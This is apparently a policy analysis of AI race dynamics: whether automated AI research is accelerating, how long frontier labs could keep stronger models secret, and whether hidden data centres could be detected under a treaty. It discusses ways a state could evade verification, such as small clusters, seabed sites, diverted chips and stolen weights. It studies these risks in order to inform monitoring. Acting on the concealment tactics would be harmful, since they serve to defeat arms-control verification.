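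If the loop is speeding up, new models should eventually improve faster. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models have started a new, steeper trend. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Epoch AI's results deserve more weight because Anthropic is measuring its own products, but they would be late to show a change that began with one developer's unreleased models. A steady trend also doesn't rule out large gains in productivity. In Jones's model, research effort has to keep growing to hold the pace constant, so AI may be supplying growth that would otherwise have come from hiring.

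### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a single condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

**return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better software > 1.**

They use 1 for the first term, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, because models gain 6.5 points when effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises about 2.7-fold, or one unit in natural logarithms. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra index point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic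 would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

The actual figure is probably lower than 15 per cent a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff did become four times as productive, as they reported, and the whole gain came over those 16 points, it works out at about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The range from METR's survey would give only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

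This is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, but it does not rule one out for 2027. The 9 per cent is an average, and the most recent points may have been worth much more than the early ones. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors, in a METR note (2026) on an earlier version, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

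Forecasts vary just as widely. In a simple METR model that IFP cites, AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of past predictions) gave 8 per cent. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could do nearly all the research and progress could still be slow if experiments took as long as before.

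### Why a lead in months can hide a widening gap

How much capability a lead of a given number of months represents depends on how fast the leader has been moving:

**gap = (leader's growth per year)^(lead in months / 12)**

Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year. This is slightly below the product of Cunningham and colleagues' figures for annual growth in training compute (four- to fivefold) and software efficiency (threefold). A developer that is six months ahead then has 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much effective compute as its follower. If the leader alone speeds up to a hundredfold a year, its effective compute grows tenfold over the next six months while the follower's grows 3.2-fold, so the lead widens from 3.2 times to 10 times.

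The leader would still have passed the follower's present level six months ago, so its lead in months would be unchanged. But the follower, at its old pace, would now need 12 months instead of 6 to reach the leader's present level. The gap on the Epoch index would have doubled from about 7.5 points to 15, nearly the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

If the leader's growth instead slowed to threefold a year, a six-month lead would shrink to a factor of 1.7.

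### What this implies for breakout time

The same arithmetic gives a rough breakout time under each view. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its systems take over all the research, its first doubling then takes 30 days, and its stock of chips stays fixed. The follower keeps growing tenfold a year, so it reaches full automation six months later.

With r at 3, the gap grows from 3.2 to about 64 in the first 73 days. Growth would probably hit physical limits before the follower's own loop began. If a gap that size gave the leader a usable lead, breakout time would be two or three months from the point of automation, plus the time the leader needed to turn better software into a weapon.

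With r at 0.7, the gap peaks at about 14 after six months. The follower then goes through its own fast early doublings just as the leader's are slowing down, and by day 300 the gap is below 5. The leader would have perhaps several months to use its advantage, but might do better to wait for a later opportunity if it could add chips faster than its rival. Breakout time in this case is between six months and never, depending on how large a gap the leader needs.

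If experiments limit AI progress so much that automating research doesn't speed it up, both sides keep growing tenfold a year and the leader stays 3.2 times ahead. The leader could then widen the gap only by adding chips faster than its rival, which takes years.

These times are all measured from full automation, which no developer has reached. A dash that began in late 2026 would first take years to reach that point, and most of the dash would look like ordinary commercial progress. If r is well above 1, a rival that waited for a visible jump in capability would have only weeks left to respond.

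## How long can an AI advance be kept secret?

A rival's warning time depends on which of four things the leading developer can hide: the existence of a stronger model, its abilities, the method that produced it, and any intention to use it against someone. Hiding the model's existence lengthens the rival's detection time. Hiding its abilities or the intention lengthens interpretation time, because the rival knows that something exists but not how much it matters. Hiding the method lengthens response time, because the rival has to repeat the research before it can catch up.

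Some of these secrets are easier to keep than others. A new model's existence is hard to conceal for long because many employees use it and some of them talk. An outsider can judge its abilities only by testing it or seeing its work. A small team can keep a method secret for as long as its members stay together and keep quiet. An intention may leave no trace, and a government may not form one until it realises that it has a lead.

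### The internal-external gap

The internal-external gap is the difference between a developer's best in-house model and the best one it has released. Some gap is normal because developers test models before releasing them. Two cases from 2026 have dates precise enough to show how long outsiders were unaware of a stronger model.

Anthropic first used Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to the model's system card. The public found out by accident on 26 March. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public by default, and the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished items open to anyone, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. One was a draft announcement that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic then confirmed that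 the model existed and that some customers were already testing it. It officially announced the model on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began.

The gap remained after that announcement. Anthropic gave access to only twelve partner organisations and about forty other groups responsible for critical software, according to the newsletter article *The Zero-Day Monster*. It later released a successor in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and is reserved for a few trusted partners. A rival that buys the public version can't easily see what the model can do in the fields that would matter in a conflict.

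The second case became public on 8 September, when OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had settled a question about fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", its flagship product, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. The company had been training the model since 28 August, according to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*.

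OpenAI had started the project because of a rumour about a competitor. In the company's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems worth $1 million each. They set the new model to work on all the open ones, and its agents had a solution about 88 hours after launch. OpenAI later traced the rumour to Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had made a breakthrough on 15 August, but only on related equations. Their secret had reached a competitor in about two weeks, and the exaggerated version was enough to set off an effort that used 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*.

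| Advance | Under way by | Outsiders learned | Interval | How they learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, internal use | 26 March | 30 days | Unsecured draft |
| OpenAI's unreleased model | 28 August, in training | 8 September | 11 days | OpenAI's own announcement |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's work | 15 August, breakthrough | 1 September | 17 days | Rumour |

These intervals probably understate how long a determined developer could keep an advance secret, because OpenAI wanted credit for its result and Anthropic was preparing a launch. The table also leaves out any model that outsiders have not yet discovered. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said in November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful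 than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing the strongest models altogether. The sources are unnamed, and many are worried about safety, which may bias their account, but the mathematical results give it some support.

If developers stopped releasing their most capable models, the gap between internal and public models would last. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected them to release such models. One participant expected developers to train a large model, never sell it, and use it to train cheaper ones for customers. Outsiders would then see the products improve steadily but would have to guess at the model behind them.

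A lab can publish a result without revealing its method. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed OpenAI's 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had improved faster than the previous trend, and credited human research rather than AI assistance. A rival would want to know whether that was true, because a human discovery is a single gain, while automated research could keep speeding up. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, but the details were too sensitive to share, and it called their evidence "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly" (quoted in the forum post *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*). Anthropic also cut commercially sensitive text from the public version of the model's risk report.

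### What a government knows about its own companies

The US government may not know what AI models American developers have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules exempt "research" and regulate "deployment" but don't clearly separate the two, so a company could use a model internally without having to report it. In April 2026 there was still no standard procedure for reporting on models used internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

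Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, before it published the system card. In the week before the launch, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of five AI companies and two security firms. But Anthropic chose what to share, and the call came after the leak.

Developers can misjudge their own models too. Anthropic admitted that, late in testing Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities. Its staff also overestimated the model, crediting it with major independent research contributions that did not hold up when others looked more closely.

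A company could have a dangerous lead before any official knew about it, so breakout need not begin as one government's plan against another. Beijing might still infer an intention that nobody in Washington had formed. A foreign intelligence service with a source inside the company could even learn of the lead before American officials did. Those officials might sincerely but wrongly deny having such a model, so a careful rival would give their denials little weight.

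### When to conceal and when to reveal

A capability can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, but that knowledge may help the rival find a counter. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, examined this trade-off for military capabilities that depend on secrecy. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) had introduced the problem through the film *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, a Soviet machine built to destroy the world after any nuclear attack fails to prevent one because Moscow has not yet announced it.

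Most earlier scholars stressed that states gain little from revealing secret capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies this for long peacetime competitions, in which a state may want political influence now more than surprise in a war that may never come. A state is more likely to reveal a capability when it could duplicate it, and so would lose less by exposing one version, and when the rival may not be able to counter it.

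A model that finds software vulnerabilities gives a mixed result on this test. Each vulnerability is easy to counter once revealed, because the software's maker can fix it. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities, and every fix removed a possible route of attack. A state that planned a surprise attack would therefore keep the vulnerabilities it found secret. But a model that can find thousands of vulnerabilities can find more, so until defenders have an equally good model, its owner could reveal a few to show its strength and hold back the rest.

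A lead in automated research is harder to counter, because the rival would need better methods or many more chips, so the leader could reveal it under Green and Long's second condition. The danger is that the rival would imitate it. A rival that knows something is possible also knows where to look, and a rumour was enough for OpenAI. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a later exchange, also discusses the spread of technology.

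A state that expects a usable lead within months has less reason to care about its influence over the following decade. It mainly needs to keep its rival from starting a response in time. Concealment is therefore most attractive just before the lead becomes usable, which is also when the rival most needs to know about it. A rival that understands this may treat a sudden silence as a warning.

Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes how a state might also reveal part of a capability so that competitors spend money countering something they only half understand. An exaggerated claim about an AI model could have the same effect, whether or not the developer meant it to.

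Companies have reasons to reveal their capabilities, since they need customers and investors. Participants in the interview study also mentioned leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of its models' perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers usually guard these figures closely, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety standards were more urgent. The chart showed the size of the gap between OpenAI's product GPT-6.2 and its next internal model, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but OpenAI did not reveal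 how it had achieved the improvement.

If a government took over these companies' research, most of the commercial reasons for openness would disappear. The few weeks that secrets lasted in 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how long a national project could keep one.

### The security dilemma of secrecy

When a laboratory has weak security, its rivals can both see an advance and steal it. Strong security prevents both, so the leader keeps its lead, but a rival that can't see what the leader has must plan for something worse. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes to protect itself makes another feel less safe.

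A rival that stole the weights of the leader's best model would erase a six-month lead in models on the day it got them running, but the leader would keep its advantage in compute. If the United States has about seven times China's compute, it could run about seven times as many copies of the same model, and its research could pull ahead again. Stealing a method would help the rival more slowly, because it would still have to train a model, but it could keep using the method in later models.

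Past espionage and leaks suggest that American laboratories have been fairly easy to observe. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said that, starting in 2022, he copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account while he was involved with technology companies in China. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. A company may therefore believe that it has a secret lead when a rival has been reading its files for a year.

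Rivals learn less from distillation, because it reaches only the models that a company sells. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fake accounts. Such accounts would have revealed nothing about Mythos Preview while it was in internal use.

Within days of the Mythos leak, Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. The press was getting information from OpenAI too. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) noted that OpenAI had finished the first stage of training a model codenamed "Spud". If more than two dozen people would discuss unreleased models with a reporter, a foreign intelligence service could probably find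 someone to talk as well.

Researchers who use a competitor's tools also risk exposing their work to that competitor. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the drafts. OpenAI denied accessing the pair's specific user data but, according to N+, did not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.

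These incidents mostly revealed that a model existed, or exposed parts of the technology around it. None gave outsiders the weights of a leading model. On this evidence, a Chinese intelligence service would probably learn of a major American model within weeks or months, though it might take much longer to establish what the model could do. There is less public evidence about how well American agencies can monitor Chinese laboratories.

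Better security would protect American leads and lengthen the time Beijing needs to detect them, but it also slows the leader. Researchers who cannot talk freely repeat each other's mistakes, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Suppose strict secrecy adds two months to a nine-month dash but keeps the rival unaware for four months longer. The leader gains two months on balance. If secrecy added five months instead, the leader would lose one.

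In principle, a state could protect its weights and methods while letting a rival see enough test results to judge the model's abilities. That would ease the dilemma, but it depends on verification that does not yet exist.

### The atomic bomb

The United States kept the Manhattan Project secret from its public and most of its government. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had been passing information to the Soviet Union for more than three years. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman told him that July about a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

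Secrecy can itself be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had gone secret. AI researchers could draw the same conclusion if a leading laboratory suddenly stopped publishing or releasing models. That clue is weaker today, because companies already withhold a lot of research for commercial reasons.

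The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design that closely followed the American one. An American aircraft flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust on 3 September, and a panel of experts confirmed on 19 September that it came from a bomb. The next day, an American intelligence memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the news on 23 September. Analysts knew a Soviet programme existed, but they had misjudged how fast it was moving.

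A nuclear test in the atmosphere releases radioactive dust, but a state could finish testing an AI model inside a data centre without producing any signal that a distant aircraft could detect. Stolen information would also help a modern rival faster than it helped the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists learned what to build from Klaus Fuchs's reports, and historians often credit espionage with saving them a year or two, but they still needed years to produce the plutonium. A rival that already had enough chips could use stolen model weights without such a wait.

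The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years and achieved less than American leaders might have expected. It helped to reassure Western Europe and may have discouraged a Soviet attack there, though historians disagree about whether Stalin planned one. It did not stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin that began that June. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, and using them would have meant a major war, so the monopoly was not a usable lead for most purposes. An AI lead might differ if it kept growing by itself, but the state that held it would face a rival that already has nuclear weapons.

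### Soviet biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, but Western governments did not understand its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

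Western intelligence had evidence long before that. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The outside world had a clear sign of the programme within seven years of the treaty, but took another decade or more to establish what it meant.

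This is the most worrying Cold War case for AI, because the technology had ordinary civilian uses, the research took place in ordinary-looking laboratories, and other states had no right to inspect them. It shows that a large state programme can hide its purpose for well over a decade. But the Soviet Union controlled travel, employment and the press far more tightly than the United States does, and its scientists could not leave for a competitor. American AI companies would find it hard to match that control. China could come closer, although its researchers also publish and attend international conferences. The programme also gave Moscow no political influence while it stayed hidden, as one would expect from Green and Long's argument.

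### The missile gap

A rival can also fear a lead that does not exist. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence projected that Moscow could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the new Corona satellites, American analysts cut their estimate of operational Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was even lower, and the United States had been ahead throughout.

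By then, the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead had already led Washington to speed up its own missile programmes. In October 1961 it announced that it had the stronger force, which ended Khrushchev's bluff. Many historians think this exposed weakness was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

The rumour that reached OpenAI in September 2026 had a similar effect on a small scale, as the company rushed to match a result that its competitor had not achieved. Between states, a misleading benchmark or a boastful announcement could lead to a much more serious mistake. Belief in the missile gap ended because analysts could photograph launch sites and count the missiles. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the images would show the building and its power supply, not the model inside.

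## Could a hidden AI data centre be found in time?

Satellite images make a large data centre hard to hide. Outsiders have already located Huawei's site at Horinger, for example.

No state currently needs to hide a data centre, because no agreement limits what it may train there. A dash that began in late 2026 would probably happen in buildings rivals already know about. A covert project is AI development in facilities hidden from rivals. It becomes attractive once states have agreed limits and let inspectors into their known sites, or once a government fears that a rival will attack those sites. Detection time then depends on how soon the rival can find the building.

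### What gives a data centre away

A data centre needs a large power supply, and it needs a lot of cooling equipment because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Satellites can photograph this equipment and the construction work before it. Grid records show a demand for power that hardly changes between day and night. Customs and company records may show who bought the chips, and the people who build or run the site may reveal that it exists.

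*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well these sources work as sites get smaller. Any agreement that controls AI through its hardware has to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, bring new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as sites shrink, because an inspector at a factory can count chips whatever the size of the cluster they are meant for, while a searcher has to pick one building out of all the others. Two of the eight proposed agreements they reviewed included no method of finding hidden sites.

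Cooling equipment is the best clue in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks like that of millions of other buildings.

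Power demand is less distinctive, even for large sites. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some Chinese ones. A foreign government cannot normally see a rival's grid records, and a site with its own generators does not appear in them.

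Intercepted communications reveal little, because the heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspected site but are no use for searching a whole country. Informants could reveal a site of any size, although a smaller one has fewer employees who might talk.

### How firm is the 10-megawatt limit?

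Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above about 10 megawatts are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single piece of open research, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four sites below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

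The program was never tested on a site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so its true detection limit could lie anywhere in that range or, with better images, below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public data. But the hit rate doesn't count false alarms. If the program also flagged thousands of warehouses, checking them would add to interpretation time, even if the right building was on the list from the first day.

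Koopmanschap and Barten think a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They stress that this range is very uncertain because intelligence agencies do not publish what they can find.

### Chips without a known owner

Records of chip sales give a rough upper limit on how many chips a hidden cluster could contain. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips in Epoch AI's data, analysts had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for as the most a hidden cluster could contain.

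This limit is weaker than it looks, because knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. A full search would find more, since the catalogue covers only the biggest sites, but a government could still order a known owner to move its chips to a secret building. The limit therefore applies more to a smuggler or a rogue company than to the Chinese or US government.

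Trade records are also slow and incomplete. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion, about 190 times the value of those shipments. C4ADS also looked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

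Even chipmakers have missed large diversions. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, TSMC produced more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules. Governments could probably track new chips from a few factories, as Koopmanschap and Barten argue, but only if inspectors also check who the customers really are.

### Data centres under the sea

Some analysts worry that a state could put a data centre on the seabed, where cold water would cool it and satellites could not see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips and their supporting equipment would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's largest underwater trial, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 megawatts.

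Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, for instance by unplugging and reconnecting a cable. They couldn't do that in a sealed capsule without raising it, so the operator would have to install many spare parts and connections in advance.

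Once the site was running, it would be hard to find. In most open coastal waters, currents would spread its heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so a microphone alone could not identify the source.

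A data centre on the seabed would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can follow these ships and watch the shipyards that build pressure hulls, but this would not help if the work had finished before anyone started watching. Teague and colleagues judge the seabed a much less likely hiding place than an underground or ordinary-looking site on land, where technicians can reach the machines.

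### How much could a state divert?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into monitored data centres. In the scenario's supplement on covert projects, the group estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

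The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal takes effect, and that both the Chinese effort and the American search are competent. It also assumes that both countries carry out the plan's other measures, which are to control the supply of new chips and use sales records to trace old ones. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The untraced 1.5 per cent is close to the pessimistic end of the range.

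A small share of the world's compute can still be a lot. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The project's median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the hidden chips. That median is not far below OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The same percentages of the roughly 20 million chips that existed then would be 20,000 to 280,000.

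Even so, the forecasters think a covert project would probably fail. In the scenario branch where China attempts one, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while declared developers use roughly 100 million for research. *Introducing Plan A* reports a calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. To succeed, it would have to progress fast enough and stay hidden throughout, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 per cent.

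One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that Beijing might gain from a covert project even if it never caught up, because the deal would slow the United States down. If so, a low chance of success would not deter Beijing. Others pointed out that the plan has developers share their research openly, so a hidden project could use every new algorithm. The forecasters reply that this is why their plan restricts algorithmic progress and relies instead on growth in compute, which a hidden project cannot copy. They also acknowledge that their team disagreed about covert projects and that the estimate is a best guess.

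Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 make up more than 3 per cent of the world total, and the low end of its range is about 1.4 per cent. Most of these chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and investigators could find many of them with Chinese cooperation. But the top of the AI Futures Project's range is realistic only if tracing works much better than export controls have so far. Beijing could hide a larger share without a deal.

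The word "unambiguous" means that the estimate covers the time needed both to find evidence and to interpret it. American agencies might have satellite images, a suspicious order for transformers and one nervous informant, and still be unable to prove a violation. A government willing to act on weaker evidence would give a covert project less time, but it would also make more false accusations.

### How long would a hidden training run take?

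A single H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If a site keeps its chips at 40 per cent of that speed on average, then 100,000 of them deliver:

**100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second**

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 25 times the compute that trained GPT-4, would then take:

**5 × 10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days**

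The time grows in proportion as the site shrinks. The table combines this with Koopmanschap and Barten's judgements about detection.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–200 | 145 days | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | about 10 | 4 years | Mostly detectable | Could stay hidden |
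| 1,000 | about 1 | 40 years | Hard to distinguish | Very hard to find |

A site small enough to hide easily is too slow to be useful for a run of this size. Sites with several tens of thousands of chips are the worrying ones, because they could finish in about a year and might escape notice. A site with 50,000 chips, for example, would take 290 days.

Whether a rival would find such a site in time depends mainly on when it starts looking. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site must be for a search to find it, but not how long the search would take. Suppose a site with 100,000 chips takes a year to build and equip. If satellites reveal it after six months, the rival has almost 11 months before the training run ends. If the rival learns of it only from an informant, two months into the run, it has 85 days. Customs records would probably come too late in either case, since investigators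 were still piecing together 2023 shipments three years later.

If the rival then needs six months to make a countermeasure effective, 145 days is not enough. The rival would have to find the site and understand its purpose at least five weeks before training began. The construction phase is therefore the most valuable time to watch. A state that had a suitable building before the agreement began could deprive its rival of most of that warning.

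After the training run, the state would still need time to turn the model into a usable lead. But a state that stole a finished model's weights, or took them from one of its own declared facilities, could skip the training. The hidden site would only have to run the model, and the rival would lose the 145 days of warning. Checks inside declared facilities would have to guard against the state taking weights from them.

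### What an open project would do meanwhile

OpenAI used half its fleet, about 870,000 H100-equivalents, for research at the end of 2025. Over 145 days at the same 40 per cent utilisation, those chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly nine times as many as the hidden site. If OpenAI used a tenth of this for final training runs, as it reportedly did in 2024, those runs would take 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The hidden project could slightly exceed that, but only by using all its compute for one run. With none left for experiments, it would have to get its training method from someone else, and a serious mistake could delay it by months.

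The open project would also keep improving while the hidden model trained. If the open project's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would grow about 2.5-fold during the 145 days of training. A hidden site with 100,000 chips is a poor way to gain a lead over rivals who are working at full speed.

If an agreement to pause requires declared developers to stop at a fixed level of capability, a hidden project only has to pass that level before anyone finds it, rather than outpace developers who are still advancing. Covert projects are therefore most dangerous under the strictest agreements, though these also give inspectors the most access.

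### Why smaller sites will matter more

If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that needs 100,000 chips for 145 days now would need about 33,000 for the same period next year and 11,000 the year after. After just over two years, it would need 10,000 chips, the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable.

That may be too fast. Some evidence suggests that training methods have improved by only 1.5 times a year at small scale, and at that rate the same fall would take almost six years. A hidden project would also have to learn about each improvement and get it to work without large experiments. But newer chips help a hidden project by fitting more compute into the same building and power supply, and so do methods that let distant chips train a model together over slow connections.

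Agreements would have to lower their limits as algorithms improved, and some proposals already set them far below what satellites can detect. One draft treaty in Koopmanschap and Barten's review would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, about a six-hundredth of the size they consider mostly detectable. Enforcement would have to rely on tracking the chips, and any that went missing before the treaty began would remain untracked.

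Consumer devices are a much smaller worry for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the Plan A team's estimate that training one leading model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No government could use that many devices in secret. But the estimate assumes today's algorithms, and each threefold gain in efficiency would cut the number of devices needed by two-thirds.

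## Could rivals verify each other's AI capabilities?

A rival that has found a data centre can estimate how many chips it holds and how much computation they could do, but still does not know what the chips are working on. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI could have switched the half of its compute that served customers to research, and an observer outside its data centres might not have noticed.

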